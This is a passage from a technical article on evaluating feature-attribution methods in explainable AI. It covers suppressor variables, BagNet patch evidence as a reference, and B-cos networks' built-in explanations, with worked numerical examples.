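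PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which adapt the activation pattern to neural networks, also scored near the top. But their heatmaps for a single image closely matched their average heatmaps and barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these explanations, which would make them poor guides to an individual prediction.

### Which methods give suppressors credit?

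*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a two-feature problem like the blood test, with correlated noise. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision.

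The same is true of pixel flipping, one of the feature-removal tests of faithfulness. Removing a suppressor hurts the model's performance, so explanations that highlight the suppressor score higher on this test.

The activation pattern and FIRM give the suppressor exactly zero. So do M-plots, which show the average output among cases that share a feature's value. A Shapley value that divides up the model's explained variance gives zero if it uses a single trained model, but not if it uses a model retrained for each subset of features.

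The observational version of SHAP takes correlations into account, but that may not solve the problem. Suppose that s and d follow bell curves with the same spread. Knowing only that x₁ = 5, the expected output is 2.5, because on average half of the reading is disturbance. Knowing only x₂ leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing both gives 2. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, x₁ gets 2.25 and x₂ gets −0.25. The suppressor keeps a small score because it is informative once x₁ is known, correcting the estimate from 2.5 to 2.

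### Additive and non-linear models

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the argument from linear models to nonlinear additive models. A feature's curve in an additive model can rise or fall steeply even if the feature has no association with the target. Their method, PatternGAM, measures how each curve's value covaries with the model's output before the link function. It then rescales the curve using a logistic regression with that curve as its only input, so a pure suppressor gets a flat curve. They report significant improvements over popular attribution methods, and over the usual reading of the curves, on XAI-TRIS, a synthetic image dataset designed to contain suppressors.

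Clark and colleagues studied a model that predicts death from hospital records and found three kinds of mismatch between a feature's curve and its association with the outcome. The model hardly used some features that predicted death on their own, and it used others that were uninformative. It also used some somewhat informative features in the opposite direction, so a reader of their curves would get the sign of the association wrong.

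Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the idea to individual predictions of any model. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's, then uses training examples near the input to measure how each feature varies with the approximation's output. They tested it on 64 × 64-pixel XAI-TRIS images, in which block shapes determine the class. In one version, smoothed background noise turns pixels near the shapes into suppressors. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such benchmarks, also links these pixels to lower explanation scores.

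PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, it did no better than two edge-detection filters, and sometimes did worse. Because these filters don't use the model, their success shows that the benchmark measures how well a heatmap locates the shapes, which a method can do without explaining the model. In the examples shown, the filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

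Gjølbye and colleagues also give an example that exposes a gap in the group's definition. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. They treat x₃ as the suppressor, and PatternLocal scores it almost zero. But x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the label on their own too, because the label depends on how the signs of s₁ and s₂ combine. A literal reading of the statistical association property would therefore rule out all three features, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark paper that such cases need a different definition.

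### The model does use x₂

An explanation that is faithful to the model x₁ − x₂ has to include the −3 that x₂ adds to the output when x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, so it cannot give x₂ a score of zero. If x₂ rises to 4 while x₁ stays at 5, the output falls from 2 to 1. If the sensor for x₂ fails and returns 0, the output rises to 5, and an engineer who had read that x₂ was unimportant would look for the fault in the wrong place.

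Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the output in an example where the model cancels it completely. This is true if the disturbance itself changes, because x₁ and x₂ then move together and their difference stays the same, but it is false if only x₂ changes. The two sides are partly talking about different interventions, one on the process that produces the data and the other on a single input to the model.

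The group's stronger objection is that editing one feature at a time can produce impossible cases. Sarpong and Commey trace the same dispute through the literature on Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional Shapley values for almost all purposes, because using the observational ones confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer observational values for risk management, because the interventional ones require evaluating the model on inputs that never occur. A black box may behave strangely on such inputs. This is less of a concern for x₁ − x₂, because the formula shows that x₂ has the same effect whatever the value of x₁.

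Methods that follow the data can also give non-zero scores to features that the model doesn't use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model F = x₁ and a second feature, x₂, correlated with x₁. The observational Shapley value gives x₂ a non-zero score, while the interventional one gives it zero. The activation pattern has the same weakness. If the blood-test model used only x₁, the pattern would give x₂ a score of 0.5 (again assuming equal spreads), although x₂ would be irrelevant to both the model and the disease. PatternGAM avoids this error because a feature that an additive model doesn't use has a flat curve to begin with.

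Some researchers want explanations to credit features the model does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Adler and colleagues, who argue that such indirect influence can reveal that a model relies on a proxy, as when lenders use neighbourhood in place of race.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application. A different version worked better in each of the two applications they compared, credit risk modelling and biological discovery. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational version for exploring relationships in the data.

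For the patient with s = 2 and d = 3, the answers are:

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's terms, or interventional SHAP | 5 | −3 | What each feature adds to the output |
| Observational Shapley value | 2.25 | −0.25 | How learning each feature changes the expected output |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 | How each feature varies with the output across all patients |

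A white-box check tests only whether a method correctly describes what the model computes. Its reference is calculated from the formula and the inputs, without using the target, so it would still be (5, −3) even if the disease did depend on d. Passing the check is a reason to trust the method to describe the model, but not to find risk factors or choose treatments.

The contributions are also specific to one model. If two features are exact copies, the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ make identical predictions on every case in the data. When both features equal 3, the contributions are (6, 0) in the first model and (3, 3) in the second. Each pair is correct for its own model, and the data don't determine which one training will produce.

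Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know only which features a model uses, for example to remove the others, but argue that an auditor usually needs more. In the additive network for Boston house prices, the exact curve for the feature that encodes the proportion of Black residents proves that the network uses this feature. It doesn't show whether the network uses it as evidence about prices or to remove unwanted variation from another feature. Determining that requires the data and, for causal questions, knowledge of how the data arose.

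Wilming and colleagues suggest in their benchmark paper that users could keep only the features that appear in both kinds of explanation. This would remove x₂ from the blood-test explanation and hide the model's dependence on a second sensor. Reporting the contribution next to the association avoids this, because a contribution of −3 with no association to the disease identifies x₂ as a suppressor.

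## What does a bag-of-local-features network settle exactly?

For tabular data, an additive model can treat each column as a feature. Single pixels make poor features for a photograph, because the colour of one pixel says almost nothing about what the picture shows. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, uses small square patches instead. It averages the evidence from hundreds of overlapping patches and ignores their arrangement.

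A bag-of-words model counts the words in a document and discards their order. Before deep learning, bag-of-features models did the same for images by counting "visual words", which are clusters of similar image fragments, and feeding the counts to a classifier. If that classifier is linear, a fragment has the same effect whatever else the image contains. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

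### How BagNet computes a class score

BagNet is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, with most of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions. A 3×3 convolution computes each new value from a position and its neighbours, so stacking them widens the receptive field. A 1×1 convolution only recombines the values at a single position.

Each remaining 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing between positions, and that spacing doubles whenever the network halves its resolution. Five such convolutions, at spacings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, give a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33 pixels. Removing the last convolution gives 17, and removing the last two gives 9. These are the patch sizes of the three published versions, BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9.

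The computation has four steps:

1. For each patch of q × q pixels, the network computes 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier turns these features into one evidence value per class. The values for one class, arranged by position, form that class's heatmap.
3. The network averages each heatmap to get the class's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability.
4. A softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities.

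Users don't have to split the image themselves. Brendel and Bethge explain in their code release, *bag of local features models*, that the network takes the whole image and that its small receptive field has the same effect as splitting it.

With N patches, the logit for class c is

logit_c = (1/N) × [e_c(1) + e_c(2) + … + e_c(N)],

where e_c(p) is the evidence from patch p. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages the features first and classifies the average. The order makes no difference, because both operations are linear. Suppose two patches have a single feature with values of 1 and 5, and the classifier multiplies it by 2. Classifying first gives 2 and 10, which average 6. Averaging first gives 3, which the classifier also turns into 6. A classifier that squared the feature would give 13 in one order and 9 in the other, and no patch would have a fixed share of the result.

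In 2019, BagNet-33 placed the correct class among its five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of the images in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The restriction to patches lowers accuracy. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists a top-1 accuracy of 64.2% for BagNet-33 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. BagNets were also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they reduce the resolution less.

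The heatmaps can expose shortcuts. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch for photos.

### What the architecture guarantees

The averaging step guarantees that the patches' shares add up to the logit. Ordinary convolutional networks can easily be given this property too. *Soft-CAM* (2025) does this by replacing their final layer with a convolution that outputs an evidence map for each class. But the receptive field of one position in these networks can cover much of the image, so a value in the lower left of the map may depend on pixels in the upper right. BagNet's small receptive field prevents this, because changing a pixel outside a patch cannot change that patch's evidence.

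Some later designs lack this second guarantee. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with attention, a mechanism that lets positions exchange information. The evidence map still averages to the class score, but a value in it can depend on more than one patch.

Together, the two guarantees imply a third, that the effects of setting two pixels to zero add up when no patch contains both. Consider a strip of four pixels with the values 1, 2, 3 and 0, and a network with patches two pixels wide. Suppose the patches' evidence for some class is x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₃x₄, or 2, 6 and 0, for a total of 8. (BagNet would divide this total by three.) Setting pixel 1 to zero lowers the total by 2, and setting pixel 3 to zero lowers it by 6. No patch contains both pixels, so setting both to zero lowers the total by 8, the sum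 of the separate effects. Pixels 2 and 3 share a patch, and their effects don't add up. Setting them to zero separately lowers the total by 8 and 6, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 8.

Brendel and Bethge state the general rule for any set of changes δ₁, δ₂, … to an image x:

logit(x) − logit(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = [logit(x) − logit(x + δ₁)] + [logit(x) − logit(x + δ₂)] + …

The rule holds exactly for a BagNet if the changes are more than q pixels apart. It has also been used to measure how closely ordinary networks resemble a bag of features.

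Each heatmap covers only one class's logit, which doesn't determine the network's decision by itself. A patch that adds 4 to every class's logit appears in every heatmap but has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's explains why the network preferred one class to the other. A patch's evidence for a class also doesn't establish that the patch shows that class. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) notes that BagNet's training evaluates only the combined prediction, so it isn't evident what label the network assigns to an individual patch.

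### Within a patch, the answer is still open

The middle patch of the strip supplies 6 of the total of 8, but the heatmap doesn't show how pixels 2 and 3 share the 6. Different attribution methods divide the evidence differently:

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Occlusion with zero, or Input×Gradient | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
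| Shapley values with a zero baseline | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

BagNet's heatmap for this strip would be (2, 6, 0) whichever of these rows is right, so it can't be used to choose between them. The heatmap would also be (2, 6, 0) if the middle patch computed 3x₂ instead of x₂x₃, in which case pixel 3 would contribute nothing. Anyone with the formula can tell these two cases apart, but in a real BagNet the formula for a patch is a deep network, so the computation within a patch is as opaque as any other black box.

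Assigning more of a patch's evidence to the pixels near its centre can't provide a pixel-level reference, because it doesn't establish which pixels mattered in that particular patch. *Self-supervised Learning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2020) cites a finding that influence within a receptive field approaches a bell curve, with most of it near the centre. That is a general tendency in networks with many layers, and a BagNet has few 3×3 convolutions left to produce it.

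Overlap between patches makes a pixel-level reference even blurrier. In BagNet-33, neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so they share 25 of their 33 columns. Away from the edges of the image, every pixel lies in at least 16 patches, and some lie in 25. Suppose one such pixel accounts for all the evidence in an image. Every patch that contains it will have high evidence, and spreading each patch's evidence over its pixels produces a blob at least 57 pixels wide, about a quarter of the width of a standard 224-pixel image. An attribution method that correctly marked only that pixel would agree poorly with this reference.

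Smaller patches locate the evidence more precisely. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) applied BagNets to brain scans and found that smaller receptive fields gave more localised predictions. On ImageNet, however, smaller patches reduce accuracy, and even BagNet-9 does not show how the network used the 81 pixels within each patch.

### How much do the sizes of the evidence matter?

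Brendel and Bethge tested whether BagNet-33 needs the exact evidence values. They set every value above a threshold to one and every value below it to zero, so the average depended only on how many patches passed the threshold. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original. They concluded that the amplitude of the heatmaps is not decisive.

The magnitudes are still the right reference for the original logit, because a BagNet with binarized heatmaps is a different model. Top-5 accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a logit can change a lot without pushing the correct class out of the top five. But the result does affect which errors a test should penalise most.

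Suppose four patches supply evidence of 9, 3, 3 and −1. One explanation scores them (9, 0, 0, 0) and a second scores them (3, 3, 3, 0). The first is slightly closer to the evidence by cosine distance, at 0.10 against 0.13, because the largest value dominates the comparison. Yet it misses two of the three patches that would pass a threshold of 2, while the second finds all three. If counting such patches is nearly enough to classify an image, a test that grades only by magnitude can rank the less informative explanation higher. Reporting the overlap between the top-scoring patches alongside the cosine distance would reveal this.

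### An answer key that has gone almost unused

BagNets provide ground truth for attributions at the level of patches. Such ground truth is usually unavailable, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes. Brendel and Bethge proposed using BagNets to benchmark attribution methods because "ground-truth attributions are directly available". But no published study appears to compute post-hoc maps on a BagNet and score them against its own heatmap.

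The closest published test, by Carmichael and Scheirer, used MNIST digits. Their additive convolutional network is in effect a tiny bag of local features whose patches are pairs of pixels. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) compared post-hoc maps with the built-in maps of a prototype network. Its similarity measures come from research on eye movements, where a map gives the probability that a person looks at each pixel. Some of these measures would suit BagNets badly because they treat maps as probabilities, and patch evidence can be negative.

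Medical researchers have used BagNets mainly as classifiers, sometimes with additions such as the prototypes in Djoumessi and colleagues' Proto-BagNets. The study of the BagNet-Transformer hybrid measured how precisely evidence maps picked out annotated lesions in retinal photographs. It therefore tested the built-in maps against annotations instead of using the maps as the reference.

Hesse and colleagues also evaluated BagNet's own heatmap, but against the model's behaviour. They divided each image into 16 squares, deleted one square at a time and recorded how much the logit fell. They then calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each square. BagNet-33's heatmap scored 0.797, while the best model-agnostic method on a ResNet-50 scored 0.25. Because these scores come from different networks, they don't show how well the post-hoc methods would explain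 a BagNet.

The exact decomposition scored 0.797 rather than 1, probably in large part because many patches straddle the borders of the deleted squares. Each square is 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. A square away from the image's edges touches 121 of BagNet-33's patches, but only 9 lie entirely inside it. Deleting the square therefore changes the evidence of many patches that are partly outside it, and any rule for assigning their evidence to one side or the other is a convention. The score also comes from a noticeably altered BagNet-33, because the deletion test required fine-tuning the networks on images with missing squares. This raised BagNet-33's accuracy by 4.2 points, more than for any other network in the published comparison.

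### How to run the test at patch level

MatchEffects, which groups a model's terms with the explainer's scores, would also fail if patches overlapped. Patches that share pixels form a chain, so the whole image would become one group and the test would compare only the totals.

A better test needs parts of the image that don't share a patch. One option is to train a network on separate tiles. *Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a BagNet variant that processed 16 patches of each small CIFAR-10 image independently and reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when a second network used a low-resolution copy of the whole image to select which patches to keep. A tester should leave out the second network, because its selection makes a patch's contribution depend on the rest of the image.

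The other option works with the published BagNets. A tester can paste fragments of photographs onto a plain background, with gaps wider than q pixels. Four fragments of 90 × 90 pixels, separated by gaps of 44 pixels, fit into a 224-pixel image and suit BagNet-33. The collage looks unnatural, but the additivity rule holds for any input. The test would then run as follows:

1. Choose one class logit and use the plain background as the baseline for every method.
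2. Replace each fragment with the background and record the fall in the logit. This is the fragment's exact contribution, whichever other fragments are present.
3. Run the post-hoc methods on the same logit and add up the pixel scores within each fragment, keeping their signs.
4. Compare the totals with the reference by rank, cosine distance and overlap, averaged over many collages. Include a control that ignores the model, such as an edge-detection filter.

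Some results are predictable. Occlusion of whole fragments repeats step 2, so it must match the reference. Shapley values also match if each fragment counts as one feature, because the fragments don't interact. Integrated Gradients matches too, apart from numerical error, because its scores satisfy completeness separately for each fragment. The test is more informative about methods without these properties. For example, Input×Gradient doubles the contribution of a fragment whose evidence is a product of two pixels, but not that of a fragment whose evidence is linear. A product worth 2 would therefore score 4 and rank above a linear contribution of 3.

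Using BagNet's raw heatmap as the reference would give Grad-CAM a good score by construction. At the last layer before the classifier, the average gradient for each feature map is the classifier's weight for that map divided by the number of patches. Grad-CAM uses these averages to weight the feature maps, so its output is BagNet's own heatmap, up to scale and any constant in the classifier, with the negative values removed.

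The network also allows an exact pixel-level check, which Grad-CAM would fail. The tester applies the attribution method to the evidence from a single patch instead of the averaged logit. Pixels outside that patch can't affect its evidence, so they should get a score of zero. The gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients pass automatically. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before it weights the feature maps, so it produces the same heatmap as for the full logit, up to scale, and highlights patches that had no influence on the evidence being explained.

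## Is a B-cos network's own explanation a reference or one more attribution method?

A BagNet's heatmap is exact for patches, but it doesn't show how the evidence is divided among the pixels within a patch. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) proposed an image classifier that explains its output at the level of individual pixels. For any image, the network's logit for a class equals a weighted sum of the pixel values, so multiplying each pixel by its weight gives a map of contributions that add up to the logit.

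A B-cos network's own explanation seems to provide the reference that a BagNet can't, but the weights it gives pixels change from image to image, so each pixel's contribution also depends on the other pixels. By contrast, a single-feature term in an additive model depends only on that feature, and a patch's evidence in a BagNet depends only on that patch.

### A unit that favours alignment

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The result depends on the length of the input vector x, the length of the weight vector w, and the cosine of the angle between them. The unit can therefore produce a large output just because w is long, even if w and x point in quite different directions.

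A B-cos unit rules this out by scaling the weights to length 1 (written ŵ), and it multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

Here ŵᵀx is the usual sum of products, and B is a number the designer chooses, such as 2. With B = 1, the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear.

Since ŵᵀx already contains one cosine, the size of the output is the length of x times |cos(x, w)|^B. It can't exceed the length of x, and reaches that limit only when the weights and the input lie along the same line. At an angle of 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the unit produces half its maximum output with B = 1, a quarter with B = 2 and about 18% with B = 2.5.

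Böhle and colleagues use a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and favours a large logit for the correct class. The network reaches its maximum output only if every unit does, so training aligns the weights with patterns that occur in images of that class. A toy example in the paper has two classification problems that share one cluster of points but differ in where the other class lies. The best weights for a linear unit differ between the two problems because they depend on where both classes lie. With a high B, the best weights point at the shared cluster in both problems.

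The same pressure discourages the cancellation that made x₂ matter in the blood-test model. A B-cos unit with weights proportional to (1, −1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the patient's values of 5 and 3. With B = 2, it would output 0.34, about 6% of the maximum for that input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, notes that a linear classifier's weights needn't align with the relevant signal when the data contain distractors. Other researchers had corrected for this after training, whereas B-cos networks build the alignment into training. This affects which model training produces, but it doesn't determine what counts as a contribution within that model.

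Alignment lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a simple B-cos network reached 93.8% with B = 1.25 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. On ImageNet, the B-cos version of ResNet-50 reached 75.9%, only 0.2 percentage points below the ordinary version.

### How the layers collapse into one matrix

For a fixed image, the cosine factor in each unit is a constant, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the layer's unit-length weight vectors scaled by those constants. The product of all the layers' matrices is a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is W(x) times the image.

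Suppose a first-layer unit with B = 2 applies the weights (0.6, 0) to two pixels with values 3 and 4, and so outputs 1.8. A second-layer unit with ŵ = (1, 0) receives this 1.8 and 2.4 from another first-layer unit. The vector (1.8, 2.4) has length 3, so the cosine is again 0.6 and the second unit outputs 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. The combined weights on the pixels are 0.6 × (0.6, 0) = (0.36, 0), which give the same output, 0.36 × 3 = 1.08.

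The explanation for a class is that class's row of W(x) multiplied element by element with the image, then summed over each pixel's colour channels. B-cos networks use six channels instead of three: red, green, blue and one minus each of these. With the usual three, a black pixel is zero in every channel and could never contribute, even if its blackness mattered. The extra channels also mean that no image is all zeros, because red and one minus red can't both be zero. Testers who use "zero" as the baseline for a post-hoc method should therefore check whether they mean an all-zero input or a black image.

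The pixel contributions sum to the logit only if the network adds no learned constants. Ordinary layers add constants called biases, which leave a remainder that can't be attributed to any pixel. In some of the networks that Böhle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, this remainder made up most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. They therefore removed the biases, including those in the normalisation layers that keep the signal in a workable range. B-cos vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, still add one learned term, a code for each patch's position, so their pixel contributions don't account for the whole logit.

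Some networks without biases learned a substitute for them. They used the edges of the image to raise the score of every class, then used features of the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Their contribution maps faithfully highlighted the edges, but this didn't help explain why one class scored highest. Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the effect, as did changing the training targets.

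### One unit, three complete explanations

The simplest test of the built-in explanation is a single unit. Let B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The dot product ŵ · x is 3 and the input has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The built-in weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). Multiplying each weight by its input gives the contributions (1.8, 0).

Input×Gradient gives different scores. For positive x₁, the unit computes x₁² divided by the length of x. Its slopes at (3, 4) are 0.984 and −0.288, and multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 2.95 and −1.15. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores, because doubling the input doubles the output, so the slopes stay constant along the line from zero to x.

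Shapley values with a zero baseline require the output for each subset of the features. The output is 3 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1.8 with both. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 3, and adding x₂ then lowers it by 1.2. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, and adding x₁ then raises the output by 1.8. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.4 for x₁ and −0.6 for x₂.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
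|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in explanation | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input×Gradient, or Integrated Gradients from zero | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion with zero | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The attributions in the first three rows all satisfy completeness but differ for x₂. The built-in explanation gives x₂ zero, yet removing it raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The weight on x₂ is zero, but x₂ makes the input longer and so lowers the cosine. In the built-in explanation, this effect appears only in the factor of 0.6 that multiplies x₁.

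Comparing two explanations makes the problem easier to see. With x₂ at zero, the built-in contributions are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Raising x₂ to 4 changes them to 1.8 and 0. Only x₂ has changed, but the whole fall of 1.2 shows up under x₁. (Whether the maps of trained networks predict the effect of changing an image is a matter for deletion tests.)

Completeness can't settle the disagreement, because many different pairs of weights are exact linear summaries of the unit at the input (3, 4). The weights (0.6 + 4t, −3t) produce exactly 1.8 there for any t. The built-in explanation corresponds to t = 0, the Shapley values to t = 0.05, and Integrated Gradients to t = 0.096. At t = −0.15 the weights are (0, 0.45), which assign the entire output to x₂, even though x₂ lowers it.

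*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, describes completeness as a sanity check that a method is somewhat comprehensive in its accounting. The check is especially useful if people rely on the size of the score, as with an insurance premium. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) works out what completeness implies when combined with two other common requirements: the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions (linearity), and a feature with no effect on the model gets a score of zero. For a smooth model, every method that meets all three requirements equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the size of the remainder is limited by how much the model curves. On a linear model the remainder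 is zero and all such methods agree, but they can differ on a B-cos unit because it curves.

The case for t = 0 is that the unit learned ŵ and multiplies x₂ by zero. The supplement to the 2022 paper describes W(x) as the matrix that the model "effectively applies to the input". But that description treats the cosine factor as given, although the unit needs x₂ to compute it. If software holds the cosine factor constant while it computes the gradient, Input×Gradient returns the built-in explanation. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation, like many post-hoc ones, relies on a form of backpropagation. They regard theirs as different because they designed the network to be explainable in this way.

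If a tester nevertheless uses the built-in explanation, (1.8, 0), as the reference, exact Integrated Gradients has a cosine distance of 0.07 from it and exact Shapley values 0.03, though both are computed correctly. Cosine distance is symmetric, so if Integrated Gradients were the reference, the built-in explanation would have the error of 0.07. The test measures how much two attribution conventions differ, and the tester's choice of reference determines which one is counted as wrong.

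The conventions agree more closely as a unit aligns with its input. Suppose the input is still (3, 4) but the weights are ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction, so the output is 5. The built-in explanation and Integrated Gradients both give (1.8, 3.2), and the Shapley values are (1.76, 3.24). In a perfectly aligned network, the choice of reference would therefore matter less. Trained networks are some way from perfect alignment, judging by how differently the built-in explanation and Integrated Gradients perform on the test that Böhle and colleagues use.

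### The grid pointing game

That test is the grid pointing game. The tester arranges nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, feeds the grid to the network as one large image, and explains the logit for each of the nine classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell showing that class. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 11%.

Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids from images that the network had classified correctly and most confidently. They smoothed almost all the maps first, so that neighbouring positive and negative scores partly cancelled. For the vision transformers they used 2 × 2 grids, where an even spread scores 25%.

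The table shows results from the extended version, which reports Integrated Gradients scores as differences from the built-in score, so the last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Architecture | Built-in explanation (%) | Integrated Gradients on the B-cos network (%) | Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
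| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 86.2 | 45.2 | 27.6 |
| ConvNext-Tiny, longer training | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| Vision transformer with convolutional first layers (base size, 2 × 2 grid) | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

In a comparison of more methods on two of the architectures, the built-in explanation scored higher than every post-hoc method, both on the B-cos networks and on their ordinary counterparts. The post-hoc methods included LIME, Grad-CAM, Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline backwards through the network. Grad-CAM also scored well, but Böhle and colleagues object that it explains only the end of the network, which is one layer out of 121 in DenseNet-121, and that its scores and LIME's varied a lot from grid to grid in the 2022 experiments.

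Integrated Gradients also scored about twice as high on the B-cos ResNet-50 as on the ordinary one. The method was the same, so the gain must come from the network. Comparing the last two columns therefore shows how easy each network is to explain, and only the comparison within a B-cos network evaluates the methods.

Even in that comparison, the pointing game scores each method against the position of the correct cell, which the tester knows from having assembled the grid. It doesn't use the built-in map as a reference for Integrated Gradients. Methods can therefore all get perfect scores and still disagree. If x₁ in the worked unit lay in the right cell and x₂ in a wrong one, the built-in explanation, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values would each score 100%, because the game ignores negative attributions, but they would disagree about x₂.

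The built-in scores also show that equally exact explanations can differ in localisation. The contributions add up exactly to the logit in both the ConvNext-Tiny and the DenseNet-121, but the localisation score is 69.6% for the ConvNext-Tiny and 92.1% for the DenseNet-121. A post-hoc method that perfectly reproduced the ConvNext-Tiny's built-in map would also score 69.6%, and a tester who looked only at localisation might reject it.

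A map's score can even rise when the map becomes less complete. When Böhle and colleagues kept only the strongest pixels in the built-in map, about 11,300 of roughly 450,000, the score went up, although the remaining contributions no longer had to sum to the logit. They concede that the game penalises small contributions from the other cells even though these may be faithful to the model.

The game reasonably assumes that a network which recognises each image confidently will mostly use the right cell, but the tester can't be sure of it. Böhle's thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), describes a stricter evaluation, which ensures that the model does not use certain regions, so any attribution to them is provably unfaithful. Like explaining a single BagNet patch, this catches methods that highlight irrelevant pixels. It can't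 be used to choose between the three explanations of the worked unit, because the unit uses both x₁ and x₂.

### Ordinary networks have an exact linear summary too

Most convolutional networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a given image, the set of units that output zero is fixed, so the network's output equals a matrix times the image, plus a contribution from the biases. If the network has no biases, the matrix accounts for the entire output. In that sense, an ordinary ReLU network without biases has a built-in explanation as good as a B-cos network's.

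In a ReLU network, the matrix W(x) is the gradient, because a small change to the image doesn't normally switch any unit on or off. The counterpart of the B-cos contribution map is therefore plain Input×Gradient, as Böhle and colleagues say. In a B-cos network, the cosine factors change smoothly with the image, so the gradient differs from W(x), and both are natural candidates for the summary.

They prefer the B-cos summary because the ReLU one, though accurate, is hard for people to read and tends to do badly on interpretability metrics. They want an explanation to summarise the model faithfully and make sense to a person. The B-cos weights meet the second requirement because training aligns them with patterns in the image. When drawn in colour, the weights look like the object the network recognised.

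This is a good reason to build B-cos networks, but it has little to do with whether their maps can serve as a reference. B-cos and bias-free ReLU networks meet the first requirement equally well, and the second requirement is close to plausibility. Anyone who accepts the B-cos map as ground truth because it sums exactly to the logit should also accept Input×Gradient as ground truth for a bias-free ReLU network. Grading LIME or SHAP against a B-cos map compares attribution methods with each other, just as grading them against Input×Gradient would.

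### Networks that make a chosen attribution exact

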